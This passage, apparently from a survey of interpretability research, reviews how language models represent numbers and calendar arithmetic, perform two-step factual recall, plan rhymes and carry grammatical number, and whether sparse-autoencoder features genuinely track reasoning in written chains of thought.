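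These were 3 of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, and the researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable ones. The grouping method may be one reason. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared ways of grouping features in Llama 3.1 8B, using known manifolds for days, colours and temperatures. Grouping features by similar direction did not reliably put those of the same manifold together. Using statistics about which features fire together, or avoid firing together, worked better.

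Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

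In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer nearly as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt containing the other day. The intervention also worked on the plane they had found by grouping autoencoder features. At layer 8 of Mistral, using that plane put the intended answer ahead of the original one by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted using labels. A group of features can therefore identify a variable that the model uses, even if no single feature in the group does.

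It is less clear whether the positions between days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Monday's representation towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt this interpretation. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3°, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Pushing a day's representation halfway towards its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

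When the text expressed uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the representation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days, rather than around the circle from one day to the other. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, so the result may not apply to a continuous one like colour. If they are right about weekdays, a dictionary with one feature per day would lose little besides the order of the days.

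### The helix and the "Clock" algorithm

Numbers have a size as well as a last digit, so a circle alone can't represent them. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark propose that models combine a straight line with several circles, a shape they call a generalized helix. They model the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C b(a)

where b(a) lists a itself, followed by cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. That makes nine entries. The matrix C, which they fit by regression, turns them into an activation vector. The period is the number of steps it takes to go once around the circle, so 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the period-10 circle. The period-2 circle only separates odd from even.

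The proposed "Clock" algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. On the period-10 circle, each unit is 36°. For 8 + 6, the angles are 288° and 216°, which add up to 504°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 144°, the position of the digit 4. On the period-100 circle, where each unit is 3.6°, the same sum is 28.8° + 21.6° = 50.4°, the position of 14. The period-100 circle would be enough if it were exact, but a little noise could make 14 indistinguishable from 15 because they are so close together on it. They are ten times as far apart on the period-10 circle.

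Adding angles is harder for a model than it sounds, because the residual stream adds vectors. The sum of two arrows of equal length at 288° and 216° points halfway between them, at 252°. To get 144°, the model needs something like the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Here the right-hand side is (0.31 × −0.81) − (−0.95 × −0.59), or about −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°. Each term multiplies a value from one number by a value from the other, and the MLPs would have to compute or approximate those products.

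Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that solves about 80% of two-digit sums, adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into logits for the answer.

Their main causal test starts with a prompt in which the first number is wrong. They replace the activation for that number with the helix they fitted for the right one and measure how much the logit of the right answer rises. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation and 6.13 when they inserted a standard nine-dimensional summary of it. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the number's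 whole representation.

GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. According to a post accompanying *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, over 70% of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly ten. These answers have the right last digit but the wrong size, as expected if the period-10 circle is precise and the rest less so. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has separate routes for the last digit and the size, could fail in the same way.

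The researchers show that GPT-J represents the two numbers as helices and then their sum as another helix, but they could not isolate the central step, in which the MLPs turn the first two helices into the third. They suspect that the MLPs use the identity above, but small models trained on modular addition sometimes use a different method, the "Pizza" algorithm, which starts from the angle halfway between those of the two numbers. The helix for the sum also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models they studied. On three of five other tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than the standard summary, so it probably misses some of the structure in how numbers are represented.

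Circular representations are common. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that different model families develop equivalent wave-like representations of numbers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes one exception, OLMo 2 32B.

### August plus six months

Feucht and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding numbers. It treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts 14 into February, rather than moving halfway around the circle that models have for months. Their team at Goodfire also found the 28 addition neurons in the model's layer 18.

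The evidence comes from copying the part of the activation that holds the sum from one prompt into another. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. Copying it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to make the model answer 14, and never made a month more likely. The model also distinguished sums that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21, which both mean September. This would be unnecessary if it found the answer by moving around a circle of twelve months.

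When Llama answered questions such as "twenty months after October" incorrectly, it had often added correctly but then failed to turn the sum into a month. The copied activation still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of these cases.

Sometimes the copied activation produced 114 instead of 14. The circles the team found at layer 18 have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds to answer calendar questions.

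The researchers still found the month circle on the word "August" throughout the model. At the end of the prompt, where the answer forms, they could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. This is compatible with the findings of Engels and colleagues, who intervened on the starting day or month. Their circle gives the model the starting month, and the model then does the addition using circles based on ten.

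Feucht and colleagues also steered the model by changing the sum's position on the number circles. For "four months after March", moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked for months, weekdays and hours, even though the team had located the circles using only ordinary sums. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* therefore describes the account as compelling but incomplete. The team did not study how the model turns 14 into February, or questions that count backwards.

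### Are the lookup features pieces of a circle?

The transcoder may have split circles like these into Haiku's features for last digits and digit pairs. A feature for "ends in 5", for example, can be computed from the circles of period 10, 5 and 2 by measuring the angle between a number and 5 on each circle and adding the three cosines. Numbers that end in 5 score 3 and all others score at most 0.5, so a feature with a threshold of 1 would respond only to numbers that end in 5.

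Other dictionaries divide up number representations in a similar way. Among features for calendar years, Bhalla and colleagues found some that fire every ten years, according to the last digit, and others that indicate the decade. The transcoder features for addition that Shabalin and Piotrowski selected at layer 18 of Llama have the same periods as the 28 neurons.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail, both as features and as a curve, how Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. Ten features track the number of characters in the line so far, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55. Together they trace a curve in six dimensions, and changing the model's position in those dimensions was enough to change where it broke the line. The paper treats the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing.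 The features are easier to find, but they split one quantity into many parts, which the paper calls a complexity tax.

Alternatively, the circles may be the approximation, and the features may capture something the circles leave out. Ameisen and colleagues found that some important features in Haiku's addition graphs respond to numbers that start with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and waves don't describe these features well. A feature for "starts with 95" would group 95 with 952, which differ greatly in size and are far apart on the period-100 circle. The helix also recovered only 7.21 of a possible 8.34 logits in GPT-J, so it left out something that affects the answer. But Ameisen and colleagues concede that some of their less important periodic features could be artefacts of a circular representation.

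Most interventions so far can't distinguish between these accounts. Replacing `_6 + _9` with `_9 + _9` should change the last digit of the answer to 8 whether the feature is a separate unit or part of a circle. A better test would use one model with both fitted circles and a dictionary, and remove everything about the numbers except the line and circles. If the features are pieces of that structure, they should keep firing on the same problems, and the model should keep getting them right. If "starts with 95" stops firing and the model begins to miss sums it used to solve, researchers could restore that feature alone. A recovery would show that the circles had left out information the model uses. Llama 3.1 8B would suit this test because researchers already have circles and transcoders for its layer 18, although they would need dictionaries for later layers to catch features that form after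 the addition.

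## Intermediate steps within a single prediction

When Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August, it computes 14, a number that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Factual questions can also need an intermediate step. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would think of Texas and then of its capital, Austin. Using an attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku takes this intermediate step and also uses a direct link from Dallas to Austin, memorized from the text it has read.

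### From Dallas to Austin

The researchers sorted the features in the graph by hand into groups with related meanings. The features in each group share only the meaning that matters for the prompt. For instance, one of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas, but its connection to law is irrelevant here.

In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features labelled "say a capital", which make the model name a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features together promote Austin. Both are needed, since Texas alone could suggest Houston, and "say a capital" alone could suggest Sacramento. The Dallas features also connect directly to Austin, without going through Texas.

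To test the graph, the team set one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the team inhibited "say a capital" itself, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

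The team then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because such features fit less naturally into a circuit for state capitals.

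### Why a swap is stronger evidence than an activation

An active Texas feature may play no part in the answer. Dallas is in Texas, so the word "Dallas" could activate Texas features whatever the question is. Inhibiting these features shows that the answer depends on them, but many kinds of damage can make a model lose a correct answer. Replacing them with California features is a more specific test, because it should change the answer to Sacramento. The prompt still contains "Dallas", and any memorized link from Dallas leads to Austin, so the model has to find the capital of the inserted state to get Sacramento. The swap doesn't show how much the memorized link normally contributes, though, because strong enough California features would override it.

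A representation can be easy to read at a place where the model doesn't use it. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) studied questions of this type in the open model Gemma-3-4B-it. Instead of autoencoder features, they used a "J-lens", which estimates what words an activation will lead the model to say from the average effect that changes at that layer have on the output. They could read the state or country at the city's token from as early as layer 7 of 34, and again at the last token, where the answer forms. Swapping the state or country at the city's token could redirect the answer in 92–98% of cases, but the model did not use the representation at the last token.

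In the Dallas prompt, the top word at the last token is "Texas" at layer 25 and then "Austin", which looks like the model moving from the state to its capital. Someone with only these readings would probably have placed the second step there.

A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one. J-lens swaps almost never worked when the task was to give a word's antonym, but copying the whole activation from a prompt with a different word worked 80% of the time. So the model was using the word, but the lens had the wrong direction for it. An autoencoder feature could fail a swap for the same reason.

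### How accurate the graphs are

The California swap tests only a small part of the graph. To test the connections more generally, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. However, the comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and some of the agreement is automatic, as in the addition experiments.

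In another test, the team made the same change in the original model and in the version of it that the graph describes. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match). The discrepancies compounded over further layers. Errors in the size of the effects grew much faster than errors in direction, and were worse for larger dictionaries. A long path through a graph is therefore less certain than any one of its links, which is why the effect of a swap on the final answer is so important.

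The number of steps in a graph also depends on the type of transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders, one per layer, contained a path of seven Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it can't show Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly reinforcing each other, as they did in the ordinary transcoders' graph. If they also do this in the original model, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model gets from the city to the country.

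Other gaps come from what the transcoder fails to reconstruct. For Haiku, the normalized reconstruction error was 21.7% even with 30 million features. The error nodes that represent the missing part have no inputs, so a path that reaches one can't be traced further back. In the Dallas graph, the researchers could still identify the main steps. But when they gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Haiku refused, and the researchers could not trace what in the text had led to the refusal. Problems like these help explain why only about a quarter of prompts gave useful graphs.

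### Two-step recall in open models

Arora and colleagues traced the state-capital circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using individual neurons and 50 questions. They found neurons for Texas places and neurons that promote naming a capital. *ADAG* (2026) describes the circuits in Llama and Haiku as very similar, with each model recalling the state first and then its capital. The Llama study used no transcoder, so the two steps can't be an artefact of one. But people found both circuits by reading graphs by hand, so they may have been biased towards the steps they expected.

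Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated the reading of attribution graphs in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They wrote 100 questions, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country, and made graphs for Gemma-2-2B using one transcoder per layer. The language model GPT-5 mini described each feature and then grouped the descriptions. In 97 of the 100 graphs, it produced a group for the correct state or country. Two of the other three graphs contained suitable features that it missed, and the third contained none.

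GPT-5 mini was also given the prompt and Gemma's most likely answers, so it could have inferred from those alone that a question about Dallas involves Texas. The interventions are better evidence. Setting the intermediate group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability, including on questions Gemma originally got wrong. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) relies less on descriptions. It varies places or other details in a prompt to make four or five versions, then groups features by how they respond.

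Earlier studies cited by Lindsey and colleagues found that models don't always use explicit two-step recall. A model can also identify the intermediate fact too late, in layers that can't look up the next fact, even if earlier layers contain it.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports much worse results when the facts are in the prompt. The test lists three people's birth years and who was born in the same year as whom. The model has to follow one link and then retrieve a year, and guessing would be right a third of the time. Even among models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, none reliably beat guessing, though the largest transformers showed first signs of the ability. The difference may be that Haiku has memorized that Austin is the capital of Texas, whereas these models had to use the result of the first step to find the right sentence in the prompt.

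### Rhymes planned in advance

Some intermediate results stay in use over several predictions. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made Haiku write a line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases.

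As in the California swap, the researchers choose the intermediate value in these interventions, and the model writes a line to fit it. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

### Grammatical number from noun to verb

To write grammatical English, a model must carry information from one word to another. In "The dogs that the woman sees", the next verb has to be plural to agree with "dogs", although "woman" is closer. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced how Pythia-70m, a small six-layer model, does this. They trained autoencoders on the output of every attention layer and MLP, and on the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

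They compared pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. First they looked for features whose activation clearly separated the two versions. Then they copied a feature's value from one version into the other and measured the model's preference for singular verbs, B, using 367 pairs such as "is" and "are". The strength of a feature's effect on a plural sentence is

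(B_patched − B_plural) / (B_singular − B_plural)

If B is −1 for the plural sentence, 2 for the singular one, and 1 after patching, the patch has moved the preference two thirds of the way from plural to singular, so its strength is 0.67. The same formula can measure a feature's effect on another feature. For one plural feature on the subject noun, the average strength was 0.75 when measured on an end-of-sentence feature that promotes plural verbs.

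The information takes two routes through attention. One goes directly from the noun to the last word. The other goes first to the word after the noun, such as "that", and from there a plural feature spreads to all the later words in the clause. This second route explains some of the model's mistakes. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb belongs to "minister" and should be singular, but the plural feature from "lawyers" makes the model more likely to predict a plural verb. Removing the feature from the last word eliminated much of this effect.

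One of the features that Solinsky and Pakhomov rejected shows why steering alone can mislead. When they turned it on at the end of sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees", it strongly promoted plural verbs. But without steering, its activation followed the grammatical number of the nearer noun, "woman", so the model could not have been using it to make the verb agree with "dogs". They therefore also required a feature's activation to differ clearly between singular and plural sentences without any intervention.

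Nearly all the noun features the researchers found were active for plurals, so they conclude that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. An output feature favours singular verbs unless a plural noun suppresses it. In larger models, the researchers searched only for features of the token vectors, so they did not trace how the noun affects the choice of verb. The table gives the strength of the most effective feature for sentences like the one about the dogs.

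| Model | Making a plural sentence singular | Making a singular sentence plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.69 |

In Pythia and Gemma, but not in Llama, removing the plural feature works better than adding it, as expected if singular is the default. The lack of singular features could also be partly due to the autoencoder. A dictionary needs only one feature for a property with two values, and it uses fewer active features if that feature marks the rarer value.

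Pythia also has no single feature for "plural noun", whereas Gemma and Llama each have one dominant feature. One of Pythia's plural features mostly marks people and organizations, such as "workers", another marks objects, such as "lamps", and a third favours art and religion. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found several features that behaved almost identically, and suspect that the autoencoder had wrongly split one feature into several. There is good evidence that Pythia passes grammatical number from noun to verb, but how many features are involved may depend more on the autoencoder than on the model.

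### What the graphs leave out about attention

For the verb to agree with "dogs", the model must retrieve information from "dogs" rather than "woman". An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing the current token's query vector with their key vectors. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders on these vectors too, to look for a feature that identifies the verb's subject. In one important head, they separately ablated each of the 1,024 features in the query vector. About 11.0% of these ablations weakened the transfer of plural information by more than half, compared with 11.6% of ablations along random directions. The autoencoder's features were therefore no better than random directions at explaining which tokens the head attended to.

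Attribution graphs don't explain how a model chooses where to attend, because they hold attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that fires on text following "(b)", but it did not show how Haiku had recognized 1945 as the right year. The team then found three features that fire on the correct option, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. The team could only guess at how the features direct attention to the right letter.

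The same gap affects tasks with clear intermediate variables. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, Lindsey and colleagues could separately change the operation (from antonym to synonym), the word (from "small" to "hot") and the language of the answer. Features taken from English prompts worked in all three languages, although the change to synonyms required activating the features at six times their normal level. But the antonym features act partly by changing which tokens the model attends to, so the graph misses an important link between "antonym" and "large".

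*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) tries to fill this gap by tracing which features make attention match one token with another. In its circuit for a Gemma model on the Dallas prompt, attention links "state" with "containing", and then "containing" with "Dallas". These links show how the model connects the words of the question, which a graph with fixed attention does not explain.

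### Causal concept graphs

*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) tries to learn the connections between features from many prompts at once. The study used GPT-2 Medium and three sets of reasoning questions (ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA). For each set, the researchers averaged the model's layer-12 activations within each of 300 prompts and trained an autoencoder on these averages, with 256 features, of which 13 could be active at once. They then took the 64 most frequently active features and fitted a linear model that predicts each feature's activation from the others, with a penalty for loops. The resulting graphs have 226 to 260 connections.

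The causal fidelity score evaluates a graph by setting a feature with many outgoing connections to zero and measuring the average change in the features it points to. This change is divided by the change from zeroing a randomly chosen feature, with the ratio capped at 10, and the score is the average ratio. Choosing features with many outgoing connections gave a score of 5.65, compared with 3.38 for choosing features by how much their activations varied, 2.48 for choosing the most active features, and 1.03 for choosing at random.

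The team calculated the changes within the fitted graph and did not rerun the model, so these scores are not evidence about how GPT-2 reasons. If feature A has activation 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 to feature B, zeroing A lowers B's predicted activation by 1, regardless of what would happen in GPT-2. The method chooses features with many connections in the graph and then uses the same graph to measure their effects. Many random features have no outgoing connections, so their effect is zero and the ratio reaches the cap. Meherab and colleagues mention this problem but treat their score as a lower bound.

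The connections also can't represent direct causes within the model. All the features come from layer 12, and activations in one layer affect only later layers. Two features in the same layer can be correlated because something earlier influences both, but neither can activate the other while the model reads a prompt. LogiQA's score, the highest at 5.77, raises a further doubt. The paper lists LogiQA prompts as nearly zero words long because the passages are stored in separate fields, which suggests that the model saw little of the problems. To test a proposed connection, the researchers would need features from two layers. They could then change the earlier feature in GPT-2 and check whether the later feature and the model's answer change as the graph predicts.

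## Features said to track reasoning in written chains of thought

Before answering, many recent language models write a chain of thought in which they break up the problem, try an approach, and sometimes identify a mistake and start again. If a feature marked one of these moves, such as reconsidering an earlier step, researchers could follow the model's reasoning without relying on its wording. Several studies report such features. Their labels are harder to check than those of the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, where swapping in California had a predictable result, because "reconsidering" has no obvious substitute and usually comes with particular words, such as "wait".

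### Candidates chosen by contrast

Researchers usually find candidate features by comparing two sets of texts, one with reasoning and one without. They record how active each feature is on both sets and keep the features with the largest differences. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by the pooled standard deviation of the activations. If a feature averages 6 on reasoning and 4 on other text, and the standard deviation is 2.5, d is 0.8, which by convention counts as a large effect.

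The two sets always differ in other ways too. Worked solutions to maths problems are longer than direct answers, contain more symbols, and use more phrases like "let's see". A large d shows that a feature separates the two sets, but not which of these differences it responds to.

In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) compared prompts containing only a grade-school maths problem with prompts that put three worked examples before the same problem. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt in two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They then took the 20 features that differed most between the two prompts and copied their values from the run with examples into the run without. This raised the probability of the correct answer in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one.

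Features chosen at random often worked better than those that differed most, so the contrast had not picked out the features that mattered. The team also recorded the model's activations before it had written any reasoning. The copied features may simply carry information from the examples, such as what an answer should look like.

### Candidates chosen by a list of words

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. R1's reasoning is full of words like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". The researchers listed the words that R1 used much more often than reference solutions to the same problems did, dropped those common in books, and picked ten by hand as signs of reasoning.

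They then gave each feature in a dictionary of 65,536 a ReasonScore:

ReasonScore_i = H_i^0.7 · μ_i(R) / Σ_j μ_j(R) − μ_i(N) / Σ_j μ_j(N)

Here μ_i(R) is the average activation of feature i near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and μ_i(N) is its average activation everywhere else. Each fraction is the feature's share of the dictionary's total activation. H_i measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words. It is 1 if the feature is equally active around all of them and 0 if it is active around only one. A feature that is equally active around only two has an H of 0.30, so its first fraction is multiplied by 0.43.

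The researchers checked the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to mark uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They tested some of these by steering. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond by majority vote over four attempts, and its answers averaged 12,400, 3,900 and 7,900 tokens respectively. The table shows how amplifying five of the seven features in the main results changed accuracy in percentage points and, in brackets, average length in tokens.

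| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 (−1,300) | −0.2 (−500) | −3.5 (−1,200) |
| 4395 | +3.4 (+2,300) | +2.2 (+200) | +2.0 (+600) |
| 16441 | +6.7 (+1,600) | +1.8 (+200) | +4.0 (+400) |
| 16778 | +3.4 (+1,700) | +0.8 (+800) | +1.0 (+1,100) |
| 61104 | +13.4 (−400) | +1.8 (−300) | +3.0 (−400) |

The accuracy gains are mostly small. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so the best result there amounts to four more correct answers. On each benchmark, the feature that raised accuracy most was different from the one that lengthened answers most, although Galichin and colleagues summarize the experiment as better performance with longer reasoning. Feature 61104, which they associate with uncertainty, produced the best AIME score but shortened answers on all three benchmarks.

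Steering shows that these features affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence for their labels, because a feature can score highly by being active around the ten words for any reason. The H term excludes a detector for "wait" alone, but not one for a hesitant, conversational style. The team also reports that the features are absent from models without reasoning training, but a feature for that style could be absent too, since models pick up the style along with the reasoning. To tell whether the features track reasoning or style, researchers need texts that use the words without reasoning and texts that show reasoning but don't use the words.

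### Why a sparse dictionary might keep only the cue

Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity itself pushes dictionaries towards such words. In their simplified model, an activation on reasoning text has two parts:

h = a v₁ + b g

The first part is a cue that always points in the same direction, v₁, with strength a. The second part stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the way a problem breaks into steps. It is random and spread evenly over n other directions, and its squared length, or energy, averages b². The dictionary is ideal, with exactly one feature for each direction and all directions at right angles.

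Since the directions don't overlap, the loss has a separate term for each feature. If the activation has size x along some direction, the best value z for that feature minimises

(x − z)² + λ|z|

The solution moves x towards zero by λ/2, or all the way to zero if x is smaller than that. This is the same shrinkage that lowered the bracket feature from 5 to 4.5 in the invented example. A cue is a single large number, so it loses little. The varied part consists of n numbers with a typical size of b/√n, and as n grows, more and more of them fall below λ/2 and disappear. The theorem puts an upper limit on the expected share of the varied part's energy that survives:

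√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / 2b

Suppose λ is 0.4b, so that anything smaller than 0.2b disappears. The last column of the table uses an exact formula from the proof.

| Directions n | Typical size along each | u | Upper limit on surviving energy | Exact expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2b | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1b | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.05b | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

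A cue of size b shrinks to 0.8b, which leaves 64% of its energy, regardless of n. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. With ten active features and 400 directions, at most 38% of the varied part's energy remains. The effect differs from feature absorption because it doesn't require one concept to be a special case of another.

The theorem's relevance to real models depends on its assumptions. The direction v₁ is whatever all the reasoning texts have in common, and it need not represent a word. If a model had one stable direction for "I am reconsidering", the theorem would predict that the dictionary keeps it. The theorem also assumes that the varied part is pure noise, with no recurring patterns for a dictionary to learn. Real reasoning may consist of recurring moves, such as splitting a problem into cases or checking a sum, and each might have its own direction that is active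 only now and then. Sparse dictionaries suit that kind of structure well. The theorem covers only how a finished dictionary encodes an activation, not how training produces the dictionary. The team presents the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and it can fairly support that use.

### Three words are often enough

The experiments apply the team's three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The feature must activate specifically on reasoning, not respond to borrowed phrases, and remain stable when the text is paraphrased.

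The main experiments used two Gemma 3 models and the Llama model that Galichin and colleagues had studied, along with the dictionary Galichin and colleagues had trained for it. The reasoning texts were either solutions to hard maths problems (the s1K dataset) or answers to general questions with the working written out. The other texts came from the Pile. Ma and colleagues cut all the texts into 64-token pieces and took each feature's highest activation in each piece. For each of 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning texts, they kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d, so these features meet the first criterion by selection.

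To test the second, the team injected tokens into text from the Pile. They tried eight methods, such as placing three tokens at the front, scattering them, or inserting a three-token phrase, and counted only the one with the largest effect. A rise of at least 0.8 in Cohen's d counted as a large effect, and anything below 0.2 as no effect. The table shows how many of the 100 features fell into each group for some of the combinations, including the ones among the main 14 with the fewest and the most responsive features. The Gemma 2 model is one of three additional models the team tested.

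| Model and reasoning texts | Large effect | Medium or small | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22, maths | 63 | 27 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, maths | 23 | 22 | 55 |
| Llama 8B trained on R1 output, maths | 46 | 31 | 23 |
| Llama 8B trained on R1 output, general | 25 | 34 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, general | 1 | 42 | 57 |

In the main combinations, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features responded to the inserted tokens, and between 23% and 66% showed a large effect. A small effect is weak evidence against a feature. "Wait" often does signal a change of mind, so a feature that tracked reconsideration might activate slightly more when the word appears in a cookery article.

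For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, inserting the tokens into text from the Pile closed only about a third of the gap between the typical feature's activation on that text and its activation on reasoning. The median activation was 26 on the original text, 69 after the insertion and 144 on reasoning. The average rose almost to the reasoning level, from 417 to 550 compared with 558, but a few very active features dominate the averages.

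That left 364 features with no clear response to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues examined 248 of them using Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google. From the texts and tokens that activate a feature, Gemini generated a hypothesis about the pattern it detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that fit the pattern, which counted if it activated the feature to more than half of the highest level seen on reasoning. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that had strongly activated the feature, which counted if the activation fell below 5% of that level. Gemini could revise its hypothesis and try again for up to ten rounds, though most features needed only one or two.

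None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini's verdict was high-confidence for 236 of them. One feature, for example, fired on working that states a goal and then lists what has to happen first, but it fired just as readily on "tourists first need to traverse the dense jungle path". Another fired where the model planned its answer in the first person. It did not fire when Gemini rewrote a sum about stickers as a plain statement that Jane starts with 7 and gives away 4. None of the 117 features from the three additional models passed either.

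The team also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three highest-ranked features, adding each at twice its maximum activation:

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Steering with feature 1053 cut accuracy on GPQA by nearly two thirds, though the paper describes the results as minimal changes or degradations, and its abstract mentions only minimal changes. GPQA questions have four options, so two of the three results are below the 25% expected from guessing, and the model was probably often failing to produce a usable answer. The drops show that the features have some effect, but not that they carry out reasoning, because such strong steering may damage a model whatever the feature stands for. The experiment used a different model and different features from those studied by Galichin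 and colleagues, so it is not a failed replication of the gains they reported.

### How far the negative result reaches

The verdicts depend on what counts as reasoning. In one text labelled "without reasoning", someone packing china decides to wrap the plates separately, then cushion the cups, then deal with the box. This text activated a feature that had also been active on plans for solving problems. If the feature represents planning, its activation here is correct, and only the label "reasoning" is too narrow. Conversely, Gemini's paraphrase of the sticker problem keeps the arithmetic but drops the step in which the writer decides to subtract, so a feature for making that decision should switch off.

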